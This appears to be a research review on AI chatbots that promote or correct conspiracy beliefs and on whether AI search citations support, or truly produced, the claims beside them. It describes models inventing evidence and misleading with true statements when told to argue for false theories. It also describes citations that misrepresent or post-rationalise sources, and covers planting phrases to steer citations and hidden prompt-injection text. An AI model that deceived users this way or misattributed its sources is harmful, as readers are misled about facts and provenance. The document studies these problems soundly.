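Facts from AI can also correct false beliefs. In earlier experiments, short conversations with a language model lowered belief in well-known conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* that relevant facts and evidence appeared to be the main reason the conversations worked. They tested whether the method would still work when few facts were available, in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People who suspected a conspiracy talked with a model that argued against it, read a list of the known facts, or chatted with a model about something unrelated.

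The conversation lowered belief in the person's own theory by about 7 points out of 100 compared with the unrelated chat, and by about 6 points compared with the list, so the list alone had very little effect. Presenting people with facts is evidently not enough, and a conversation has the advantage of responding to the reasons a person gives. After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence than it had with older theories. It more often urged caution, asked questions and recommended credible sources, and this still reduced belief.

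The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked with the model were less likely to think the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting.

AI can also raise belief in conspiracy theories, by about as much as it lowered it in one experiment. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. GPT-4o with its usual safeguards raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. A version without safeguards had similar effects. With the safeguards,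 22.8% of the model's claims were false when it argued for a theory, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one.

People rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger. However, large changes of mind were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the experiment with the unsafeguarded model, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of people who heard the case for it.

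In a further experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a theory, its share of false claims fell to 5.9% and its effect on belief fell to 4.6 points. Conversations still contained about twelve relevant checkable claims on average, almost as many as before. In about 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed and often argued against it instead. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as before. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before.

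Here the falsehoods apparently did make the model more persuasive, unlike in the political experiments. The subjects may explain the difference. Both sides of a dispute about housing or immigration can usually find plenty of true facts, so adding invented ones makes little difference. A false theory has fewer true facts in its favour, so a model that can't invent any has to use weaker material. The instruction may also have made the model's tone more cautious, in which case truthfulness accounts for only part of the drop.

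The truthful version still raised belief. In all three GPT-4o experiments, most of the claims in favour of the theories were accurate. The model could choose suggestive facts, leave out their context or place true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or misleading people with true statements. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately could find them all accurate.

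In their fourth experiment, the researchers used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, with 40.7% of its claims false. Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 points with 82.1% false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 88.6% false. These three models differ in many ways, but the results give no sign that lying more makes a model more persuasive. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief fell by 14 points.

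Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After a conversation against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 points. After a conversation in favour, it rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe, although nobody in the experiment published anything.

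Corrections worked well. At the end of the first experiment, a second conversation rebutted the model's false claims in favour of the theory, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. One participant who talked to standard GPT-4o went from 49% to 99% confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour, then dropped to 10% after the correction. But these corrections came immediately, from a system that had a record of the conversation and instructions to rebut the false claims in it. People who read a misleading answer at home rarely get such a correction.

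## How often do cited sources fail to support AI answers?

Readers of a misleading AI answer can open the pages it cites, but this helps only if those pages contain what the answer claims. Auditors of AI search systems have found that the cited pages often don't. Published failure rates range from about one claim in ten to more than half, and much of this variation comes from what the auditors counted and which questions they asked.

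### Recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that help in comparing audits. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support:

citation recall = fully supported statements / all statements about the world

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement beside them:

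citation precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations, and F is the number that fully support their statement. P is the number that support only part of their statement. Partially supporting citations count only if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

Suppose an answer about a weedy lawn has four sentences. The first says that dandelions regrow from pieces of root, and cites a page that confirms it. The second says to mow high and water deeply, and cites one page about mowing and another about watering. The third recommends corn gluten in spring, but links to a page about autumn fertiliser. The fourth says that most lawns recover within a year, and cites nothing. Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations count, so precision is 75%. If the watering page were irrelevant, the second sentence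 would no longer have full support and the mowing page would stop counting too, so both measures would drop to 25%.

Auditors need to measure both citation recall and citation precision, because a system could raise its recall by citing every page on the web after every sentence, but its precision would then be very low. Neither measure shows whether the system took a claim from the page it cites.

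Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four early AI search engines in February and March 2023, and 34 trained annotators judged the answers. The questions included old Google searches and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. On the essay questions, citations fully supported only 44.3% of the sentences. Liu and colleagues suspect that systems write unsupported statements when their search finds nothing that answers the question directly.

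| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Fluency (out of 5) | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.43 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.59 | 4.62 |

Annotators rated YouChat the most fluent and useful of the four systems, although its citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine. Across the systems, usefulness and citation precision had a correlation of −0.96. The averages in the table give a correlation of about −0.84 between fluency and citation precision. The exact values mean little because there are only four systems and their ratings differ by less than 0.3 points.

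One plausible reason for this pattern is that Bing Chat copied or closely paraphrased its sources more than the other systems did, which made its citations accurate but its answers less relevant. When the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. A system that strays further from its sources has more freedom to write a fluent, relevant answer. Whatever the reason, the annotators could not rely on good prose as a sign that the citations were accurate.

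### 98,020 claims from AI Overviews

When an audit scores whole sentences, one unsupported detail makes the entire sentence fail. Many later auditors have instead split answers into atomic claims, which a person can check separately. Xu and colleagues did this with the 7,583 AI Overviews they collected in March and April 2026.

The researchers saved the text of the cited pages and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to break each Overview into claims. They instructed it to put one fact in each claim, replace pronouns with names, and leave out opinions and advice. An Overview about the 2026 NFL Draft became 13 claims, such as that the first round would start at 8 p.m. Eastern time on Thursday, April 23. They then used the same model to check entailment, or whether one text implies another, by comparing each claim with all the pages the Overview cited and giving it one of five labels.

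| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. |
| Vague support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. (A cited page gives this time for the 2025 ceremony.) |
| Sources in conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024. (One cited page gives 2023.) |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. (The cited pages describe a flyby.) |
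| Not mentioned | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS. (No cited page mentions AXS.) |

The last three labels add up to 11.0% of the 98,020 claims. Many of the claims that no page mentions may be true, but a reader can't confirm them from the links. The contradicted claims are more serious because the Overview cites a page that disproves, or at least contradicts, them. Vague support counts as support, which seems generous in the case of the Oscars.

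Two annotators checked samples of the model's work. Only 24 of 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts. In the NFL example, the Overview names ESPN as a broadcaster, but none of the 13 claims covers this. The annotators agreed with 98 of 100 labels, and the other two overstated how well the source supported the claim. They reviewed only 20 examples of each label, so the true error rate could be noticeably higher.

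The audit's findings are also limited because it left out advice. In an answer about a weedy lawn, the reader will act on the instruction to spray in early autumn, which the audit would have skipped.

The 11.0% figure may also be too high. The researchers didn't collect pages from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the references, so a claim from a YouTube video could be counted as unsupported. Of the claims that were contradicted or not mentioned, 5,658 came from Overviews that cite at least one such site. If the missing pages supported all of these claims, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3%.

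That floor is probably too low, because other cited pages contradict about a quarter of those 5,658 claims. If a YouTube video supported the contradicted claims, they would then have conflicting sources, which the audit also counts as a failure. If the missing pages supported only the claims that no collected page mentions, the rate would be about 6.7%.

Live information causes further false alarms. An Overview might give a temperature that had changed on the cited page by the time the crawler read it. This is the main reason only 48.2% of claims in the climate category passed. But that category had just 128 Overviews, so it probably adds less than a percentage point to the overall failure rate. Health had the best support, at 94.8%, followed by politics at 93.7%, though the health figure comes from only 74 Overviews. Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter requirements to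 subjects where errors do more harm.

### Failures come in clusters

The average Overview had 12.9 claims. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of failing, the share of Overviews without any failures would be 0.89^12.9, or about 22%. The actual share was 41.9%.

Differences in length explain part of the gap, because short answers are much more likely to be flawless. If half the Overviews had six claims, half had twenty, and claims failed independently, about 30% of Overviews would be flawless. The rest of the gap suggests that failures cluster in particular Overviews. The worst Overviews also suggest this, since 205 had support for fewer than half of their claims, and 64 had support for none. If every Overview had 13 claims and each claim failed independently, we would expect only one or two Overviews to have support for fewer than half.

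When a search finds the wrong pages, many claims in the same answer can end up unsupported. Many claims can also look unsupported because the researchers failed to collect a page, so the audit itself may have produced some of this clustering. A reader who finds one unsupported claim still has good reason to be more suspicious of the rest of the answer.

Even if an answer checks out, the next person to run the same search may not get a good one. Xu and colleagues compared pairs of Overviews produced for the same search on different days. The text was identical in only 0.06% of pairs, and the set of links was identical in 0.24%.

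### Do better sources help?

Xu and colleagues found that Overviews cited more credible sites, on average, than those linked on the first page of ordinary results, so one might expect fewer unsupported claims in their answers. The credibility score they used runs from 0 to 1 and combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook 0.407. The sites that Overviews cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the first-page links.

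But this advantage depends on counting links far down the page, where few people look. The top ordinary result averaged 0.777, compared with 0.740 for the Overviews' references on the same searches. Only 60% of the Overviews' references and 49% of the ordinary links had a score. When the researchers used a different rating, based on how news sites link to one another, they found no significant difference.

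Xu and colleagues describe source quality and claim support as largely independent, but they report no direct test of this. Their results by topic suggest the two may be connected. The five best-supported topics all had average source quality scores of at least 0.737, while shopping, technology, and jobs and education, which were among the worst supported, scored between 0.619 and 0.687. This is weak evidence because the topics differ in many other ways.

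*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is a larger audit, covering ten models from five companies. The researchers asked the models 11,200 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and used an entailment checker to assess 761,495 citations. In 30.6% of them, the answer misrepresented the cited page, which includes making a claim that was nowhere on it. In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

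The published breakdown implies that about 6.6% of citations both pointed to an unsuitable page and distorted its content, compared with about 8.3% if the two problems were unrelated. It also implies that answers distorted about 24% of the unsuitable pages they cited and 33% of the suitable ones, so support was slightly worse when the sources were better.

Differences between models probably account for much of this. GPT-5 cited many official sites, and only 8.0% of its citations were to unsuitable pages, but it distorted the page in 42.3% of cases. Claude Haiku distorted only 12.3% of its cited pages, but 30.1% of them were unsuitable. A company that improves the pages its system cites evidently still has to make sure the system reports them accurately.

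### Why other audits find more failures

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's needs. Auditors who seem to disagree have often asked different questions, but even those who ask only about support can reach very different figures.

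Seo and colleagues found distortion in 30.6% of citations, nearly three times the failure rate Xu and colleagues found for claims in AI Overviews. One reason for the gap is that Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited anywhere in the Overview supported it, even if the link appeared beside a different sentence. Seo and colleagues judged each citation against its own sentence. If a claim had three citations and only one supported it, they would count two failures, while Xu and colleagues would count one supported claim.

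The questions also differed. More than a third of the Overviews were about sports, where news reports usually state the facts plainly. Seo and colleagues chose Stack Exchange communities where good answers take expertise and companies have a commercial interest in what people believe. They could retrieve only 58% of the cited web addresses. Most of the failures were on forums and question-and-answer sites, so their figures don't cover every kind of source equally.

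An answer's conclusion says little about whether its citations support it. On one test question, about fish oil and vitamin A, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and distorted none of those citations. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed the check.

Reported failure rates also rise when auditors count whole answers instead of individual claims or citations. In Xu and colleagues' data, 11.0% of claims failed, but 58% of the Overviews contained at least one failed claim. Seo and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet distorted the page in 13.1% of citations, but 62.9% of its answers, which averaged 12.7 citations each, had at least one distortion. Long answers with many citations therefore look worse by this measure even if each citation is as reliable as in a short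 answer.

In the best-known medical audit, the failure rate for answers can also be confused with the rate for individual statements. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a tool they built, SourceCheckup, to test seven models on 800 medical questions. They checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and had doctors assess results independently. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, nearly half of the answers were not fully supported, but only about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. If statements failed independently, those two rates would imply about two statements per answer. Medical answers are usually longer, so the failures probably clustered in certain answers here too.

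Another way of counting looks at all the sources an answer lists, including those it never cites. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine systems, some of them in "deep research" modes that run many searches and write long reports. About half of the questions came from a website about public controversies, and the rest from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. For each answer, the researchers made two grids, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. They marked which sources each statement cited in the first grid and which sources supported it in the second. Then

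citation accuracy = marks in the same place in both grids / marks in the citation grid

citation thoroughness = marks in the same place in both grids / marks in the support grid.

Citation accuracy is similar to citation precision. A statement counts as unsupported only if no listed source supports it. In the worked example given with the definitions, one of six relevant statements is unsupported, but three of seven citations are wrong. Some of the wrong citations are therefore attached to statements that another listed source supports. The other five of the eight measures include one-sidedness and how many listed sources an answer never uses. YouChat's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left two-thirds of them uncited.

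GPT-5's deep research mode did best in the August 2025 results, with 12.5% of relevant statements unsupported and a citation accuracy of 79.1%. Perplexity's deep research mode had 97.5% of relevant statements unsupported and a citation accuracy of 58.0%, two figures that are hard to reconcile. Its average answer had about thirty statements, seven of them relevant, and about six citations. Three or four of those citations would therefore be accurate, yet on average fewer than one of the seven relevant statements was supported. Perhaps most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the researchers' model had classed as irrelevant, in which case that classification had a large effect on the result.

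The paper is also inconsistent about Gemini's citation accuracy, which is 50.3% in the results table and 40.3% in the text. The entailment checker's verdicts correlated with human judgments at 0.62 on 100 checks, so the figures for individual systems are rough.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested whether chatbots could identify an article from an excerpt. It did not test whether cited sources support AI answers, though it is often cited as evidence of that. The Tow Center took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight chatbots, and asked them for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

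The researchers chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search would match to the original article within the first three results, so the task was easy for a search engine. The chatbots were bad at identifying the source of an excerpt and rarely signalled doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. However, the task was unlike most people's use of a chatbot, and the study didn't measure how often a page cited in an ordinary answer supports the claim beside it.

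### Is citation improving?

Links in AI answers seem to work more often than they used to. In the Tow Center test, more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited made-up or broken addresses. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations, and at least 94% of the links from the eleven OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models worked. The tasks were different, but a gap this large probably reflects some progress. Links can also break after a page moves. Seo and colleagues describe a model that cited a US climate assessment at a government address that had been shut down months earlier.

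There is much less evidence that support has improved. Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC also tested whether each cited page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the same eleven models, at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who clicks on a link will therefore usually find a relevant page, and may have to read it closely to notice when it doesn't support the claim.

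Newer models did not consistently do better. Support fell from 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 54.2% with Opus 4.6, and from 58.8% with GPT-5.2 to 47.7% with GPT-5.4. It rose from 51.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 58.7% with Sonnet 4.6. These comparisons may rest on few reports. The paper describes 130 research questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% match 25 and 29 out of 30, and no whole number out of 130 gives either rate.

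The scoring was also strict. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding sentences without citations, including any it was not intended to cover. This may make all the models look worse than they are, especially those that write long passages with one link at the end.

In Seo and colleagues' audit, bigger models did not reliably distort fewer of the pages they cited. Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku had almost the same distortion rate, and the larger of two Gemini models did slightly worse than the smaller one. The company behind a model accounted for 88% of the variation in distortion, which suggests that each company's search and citation set-up matters more than model size. Perplexity's reasoning model was an exception. It gave half as many citations as the company's standard model and distorted 18.0% of the pages it cited, compared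 with 34.1% for the standard model.

It is unclear whether wrong citations are becoming less common. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, write that they are, and cite Onweller and colleagues for the remaining problems. But Onweller and colleagues tested each model at one point in time, and their comparison of older and newer models shows no clear improvement. Comparing the 2023 and 2026 audits can't show a trend either, because they used different questions, units and rules for what counts as support. To measure one, an auditor would have to put the same questions to successive versions of a system and score the answers in the same way.

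More searching doesn't seem to solve the problem. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their search tools before writing. With a limit of two uses, the cited pages supported about 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, those figures fell to 17% and 58%, although nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

The researchers attribute this to information overload. A model that reads more pages has more chances to mix up which page each fact came from. Longer searches may also lead models to make more specific claims, which are harder for any single page to support. A report based on many searches may therefore look better researched while its individual citations are less reliable.

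## Does a supporting citation show where a claim came from?

A model can write a claim from memory and then cite a page that supports it, even though the claim didn't come from that page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Suppose a system retrieves one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. The system answers "Berlin" and cites the document about the capital. This citation is faithful if the model used that document to produce the answer. If the model produced the answer from its training and then found a document that supported it, the citation is post-rationalised, although the reader sees the same text. A model that only matches words might even cite the nightlife document because it contains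 "Berlin", and that citation would be both post-rationalised and wrong.

Formally, a citation is faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, and the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation "correct" if the cited document supports the statement, which is what most audits measure. For the citation to be faithful, the document must also have influenced the statement. Nobody can observe that influence in a single answer, so they describe two tests that a faithful citation should pass, though an unfaithful one could pass them too. If someone changes the relevant information in the document, the model should change its statement or reach it by another route, such as a different document or its memory. If someone adds irrelevant material, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

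### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested whether irrelevant material changes a model's citations. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They gave it real search questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor Penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again.

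The bare phrase contains no information about penguins, so it gives the model no good reason to cite the document. But when the researchers inserted it into a document that the model had considered relevant and left uncited, the model cited that document 57% of the time. The rate was 55% for documents it had cited for something else and 12% for random documents.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalised, but the 57% is the share of planted phrases that led to a citation. It shows how easily someone can get this model to cite the wrong document, and is weak evidence of how often its ordinary citations are unfaithful. It is also an early result from one model and one dataset. The researchers acknowledge that their test assumes the planted phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, which they did not check.

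### Changing a fact in every document

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested causal influence more directly by changing facts in the documents. A model first answered a question from five retrieved passages. The researchers then found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false number throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked the same question again.

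If the model now gives the false number, it relied on the passages. If it gives the original number, which no longer appears in its input, it relied on memory. The researchers exclude questions that contain the number, and generally discard answers that give neither number or both.

For example, the researchers changed the passages about the Seljuk Empire to say that it began in 1866. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages. When the researchers changed the release date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model followed its source and wrote, falsely, that Apple released the phone on June 29, 1967.

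| Model | Claims from memory | Share of those claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% (1 of 6) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% (12 of 27) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% (36 of 38) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% (35 of 35) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% (50 of 56) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% (66 of 70) |

The number before the B in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The four larger models cited documents for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing from the presence of a citation about whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

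Larger Qwen models generally relied on memory more, perhaps because they have memorized more facts. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the numbers without seeing any documents, and 13.2% of the claims involving those numbers came from memory. For the 205 numbers it could not produce, the share was 2.9%.

These rates depend heavily on how far the new date is from the original. In the main test, the researchers moved dates by 18 to 40 years. When they moved them by only two to five years, the share of claims from memory fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. When they moved them by 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, and a model that does so may have used the original passage before the researchers changed it. Wallat and colleagues' definition allows for this, since a model can fall back on memory when a document changes. The smallest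 changes therefore give the best estimates, but these exist for only two models.

In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the false number and the one it had learned in training, and added an objection to the source. Given a document that dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it repeated the date and added that the dates seemed "unusually high". Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the documents. Leaving them out would have raised the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

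Small mistakes in such a test can also distort the results. In an earlier version, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to remember it. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Three people then judged a sample of answers from Qwen2.5-14B, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label 82.8% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the automatic label credited the documents, but the people thought the model had used memory.

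The test needs a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, so it mostly covers dated facts. About 70% of answers in the main dataset contained one. Only 16.5% did in a dataset that asks for explanations and 21.8% in one that asks for lists, and the researchers found just four claims from memory in the first and three in the second. Nobody knows whether the results hold for claims without numbers, or whether the trend with model size continues in models much larger than 14 billion parameters.

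### Why the estimates differ so much

Wallat and colleagues counted how often a planted phrase led a model to add a citation (57%), while Abbas and colleagues counted how often a model ignored a changed fact (8%). Both rates can be accurate because a model could take its answer from the right document and still add a citation in response to a planted phrase.

But the planting test gave much lower figures when Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated it with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, and stricter rules in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

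This happened for 14.0% of claims from Natural Questions, the dataset Wallat and colleagues used. On three other datasets, the rates were 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9%. Khan and Bhuyan included every test, whereas Wallat and colleagues left out the 30% to 37% of answers in which the original phrase did not reappear. If none of the omitted answers would have counted, including them would lower the 57% to between 36% and 40%.

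The citation format probably matters too. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop the original source to cite the planted one. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the planted document and keep the original.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran the test without planting a phrase, which showed that a raw count of citations can mislead. With a planted phrase, the model again cited documents it had already cited for another sentence 79% to 90% of the time. Without the phrase, the rate was 100%, because the researchers had picked documents that the model cited.

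Even their 14.0% may include some faithful citations. Once the researchers have planted the words, the document does contain them, so the model may be following its instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check how often it applies.

### Facts that really changed

Researchers can also use facts that change on their own to test commercial systems on real web pages. For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after February 2026, such as footballers' clubs and companies' revenues. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search. In 2.6% of the graded answers, the model cited a page that contradicted what it had written. When the researchers gave several models the same fixed search results, the rates ranged from 1.0% for Luna to 9.4% for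 Qwen3-8B.

Most of these contradictions came with outdated answers. When the researchers asked open questions and requested sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers contradicted the claim, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current ones.

Some of the outdated answers came from search results rather than memory. For 70% of the facts about athletes, at least one search snippet still gave the old club, and the models often answered from snippets without opening a page. Luna did so in 53.6% of its searches. When it wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was still the head of PayPal, it cited an old article on PayPal's own site without opening any pages.

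A reader who opens a page that contradicts the answer can notice the error. But if a model draws a claim from its training data and the claim is still true, it can cite a page that agrees, and nobody will notice that the claim didn't come from that page. The 2.6% therefore excludes the post-rationalised citations that are hardest to detect.

### Why entailment checkers don't help

Entailment checkers could not detect whether a claim came from memory or from the documents. Abbas and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the documents. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The main checker averaged 0.51 across the six models, and three others did little better.

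When a model answers from memory, it picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so a checker finds that the source supports the claim. In ordinary use, a checker that looks only at support therefore cannot tell whether the claim came from that source. For example, if the cited page and the answer both give 1037 as the year the Seljuk Empire began, even a perfect checker would approve the citation whether or not the model had used the page.

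But this can't explain the result of the experiment, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage. None of the 35 claims that Qwen2.5-7B made from memory appeared in the passage it cited, while 96.5% of its cited claims from the documents did. A good checker should have separated the two groups easily, but this one gave the claims from memory slightly higher support scores on average (0.33 against 0.21). It evidently gave too little weight to the number, perhaps because everything else in the claim still matched the passage.

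### Comparing the model with and without its documents

Researchers who can run the model themselves can look for causal influence by removing documents and measuring what changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that does this sentence by sentence. It removes random sets of sentences from the documents and calculates how likely the model would be to write the same answer each time. It then fits a simple equation,

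log[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

Here p is the probability of the original answer, b is a constant, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is kept and 0 if it is removed. The weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i contributed to the answer. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, the researchers needed only 32 random removals to find the two of 98 sentences that were mainly responsible.

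ContextCite can find a source that a support check would miss. If a model misreads a warning as a recommendation, no sentence in the source supports the answer, but ContextCite can still identify the warning as the source. It can also help find instructions that an attacker has hidden on a web page. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, it ranked the attacker's text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

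ContextCite did no better than chance when Abbas and colleagues used it to identify claims a model had made from memory, scoring 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B. The method tests passages by removing them. Removing a passage may change the answer little if another passage contains the same fact or the model remembers it, so the result may not show where the claim came from.

Abbas and colleagues got the best results by comparing the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the documents, at the exact point in the answer where the number appears. If the model has memorized 1037, it already gives that number a fairly high probability without the documents, so adding them changes little. If it needs the documents to produce a number, adding them changes the probabilities a lot. This comparison had an average AUROC of 0.79. Averaging the comparison over the whole sentence lowered the score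 to about 0.7, because most of the other words carry no information about where the number came from.

The model's confidence with the documents present could not show on its own whether the number came from them. Once a passage states the number, the model's confidence in it is high whether or not the model would have produced it without the passage. To find out what the documents contributed, someone has to run the model again without them.

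### Why the best detector isn't ready

Most warnings from a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 would be wrong, because so few claims come from the model's memory. Suppose 82 of 1,000 claims do, and the detector catches half of them while wrongly flagging 15% of the rest. It would flag 41 claims correctly and about 138 incorrectly.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of error. If missing a claim from memory is c times as bad as a false warning, flagging helps only when

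precision > 1 / (1 + c),

where precision is the share of warnings that are correct. If both errors are equally bad, more than half of the warnings have to be correct. The best precision in Abbas and colleagues' test was 45%, so flagging made things worse for every model. If a missed claim is five times as bad, the threshold falls to about 17%, and flagging reduced the total cost for Qwen2.5-14B by up to 46%. But the detector would then have to flag about a third of all claims.

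The detector also measures whether the model could produce a number from memory, not whether it did. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the numbers without documents, but it followed the changed passages for 191 of them. Among these 220, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.65. In ordinary use, the passages usually agree with the model's memory, which makes it even harder to tell whether the model relied on the passages or its memory.

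The researchers also knew which number to examine. When the detector had to check every number in the answer and pick the most suspicious one, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The detector also needs the model's word probabilities with and without the documents, which the companies behind the leading closed models do not provide.

### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to see what makes it add a citation. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", with either a document that gave the answer or an unrelated one. They then copied individual internal signals from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation after its answer. This technique is called activation patching.

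Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. Early in its processing, the model seems to mark "Uganda" in the question as a name that appeared earlier in the document, and later parts of the model combine this mark with other signals. Copying the signal at that one word from one run to the other was enough to restore or prevent the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than one would expect if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it.

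When researchers amplified the parts of the model involved in citing by 20%, it added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers hardly changed. This suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes. If citing relies on matching names, that would also help explain why planting a few words in a document can get it cited.

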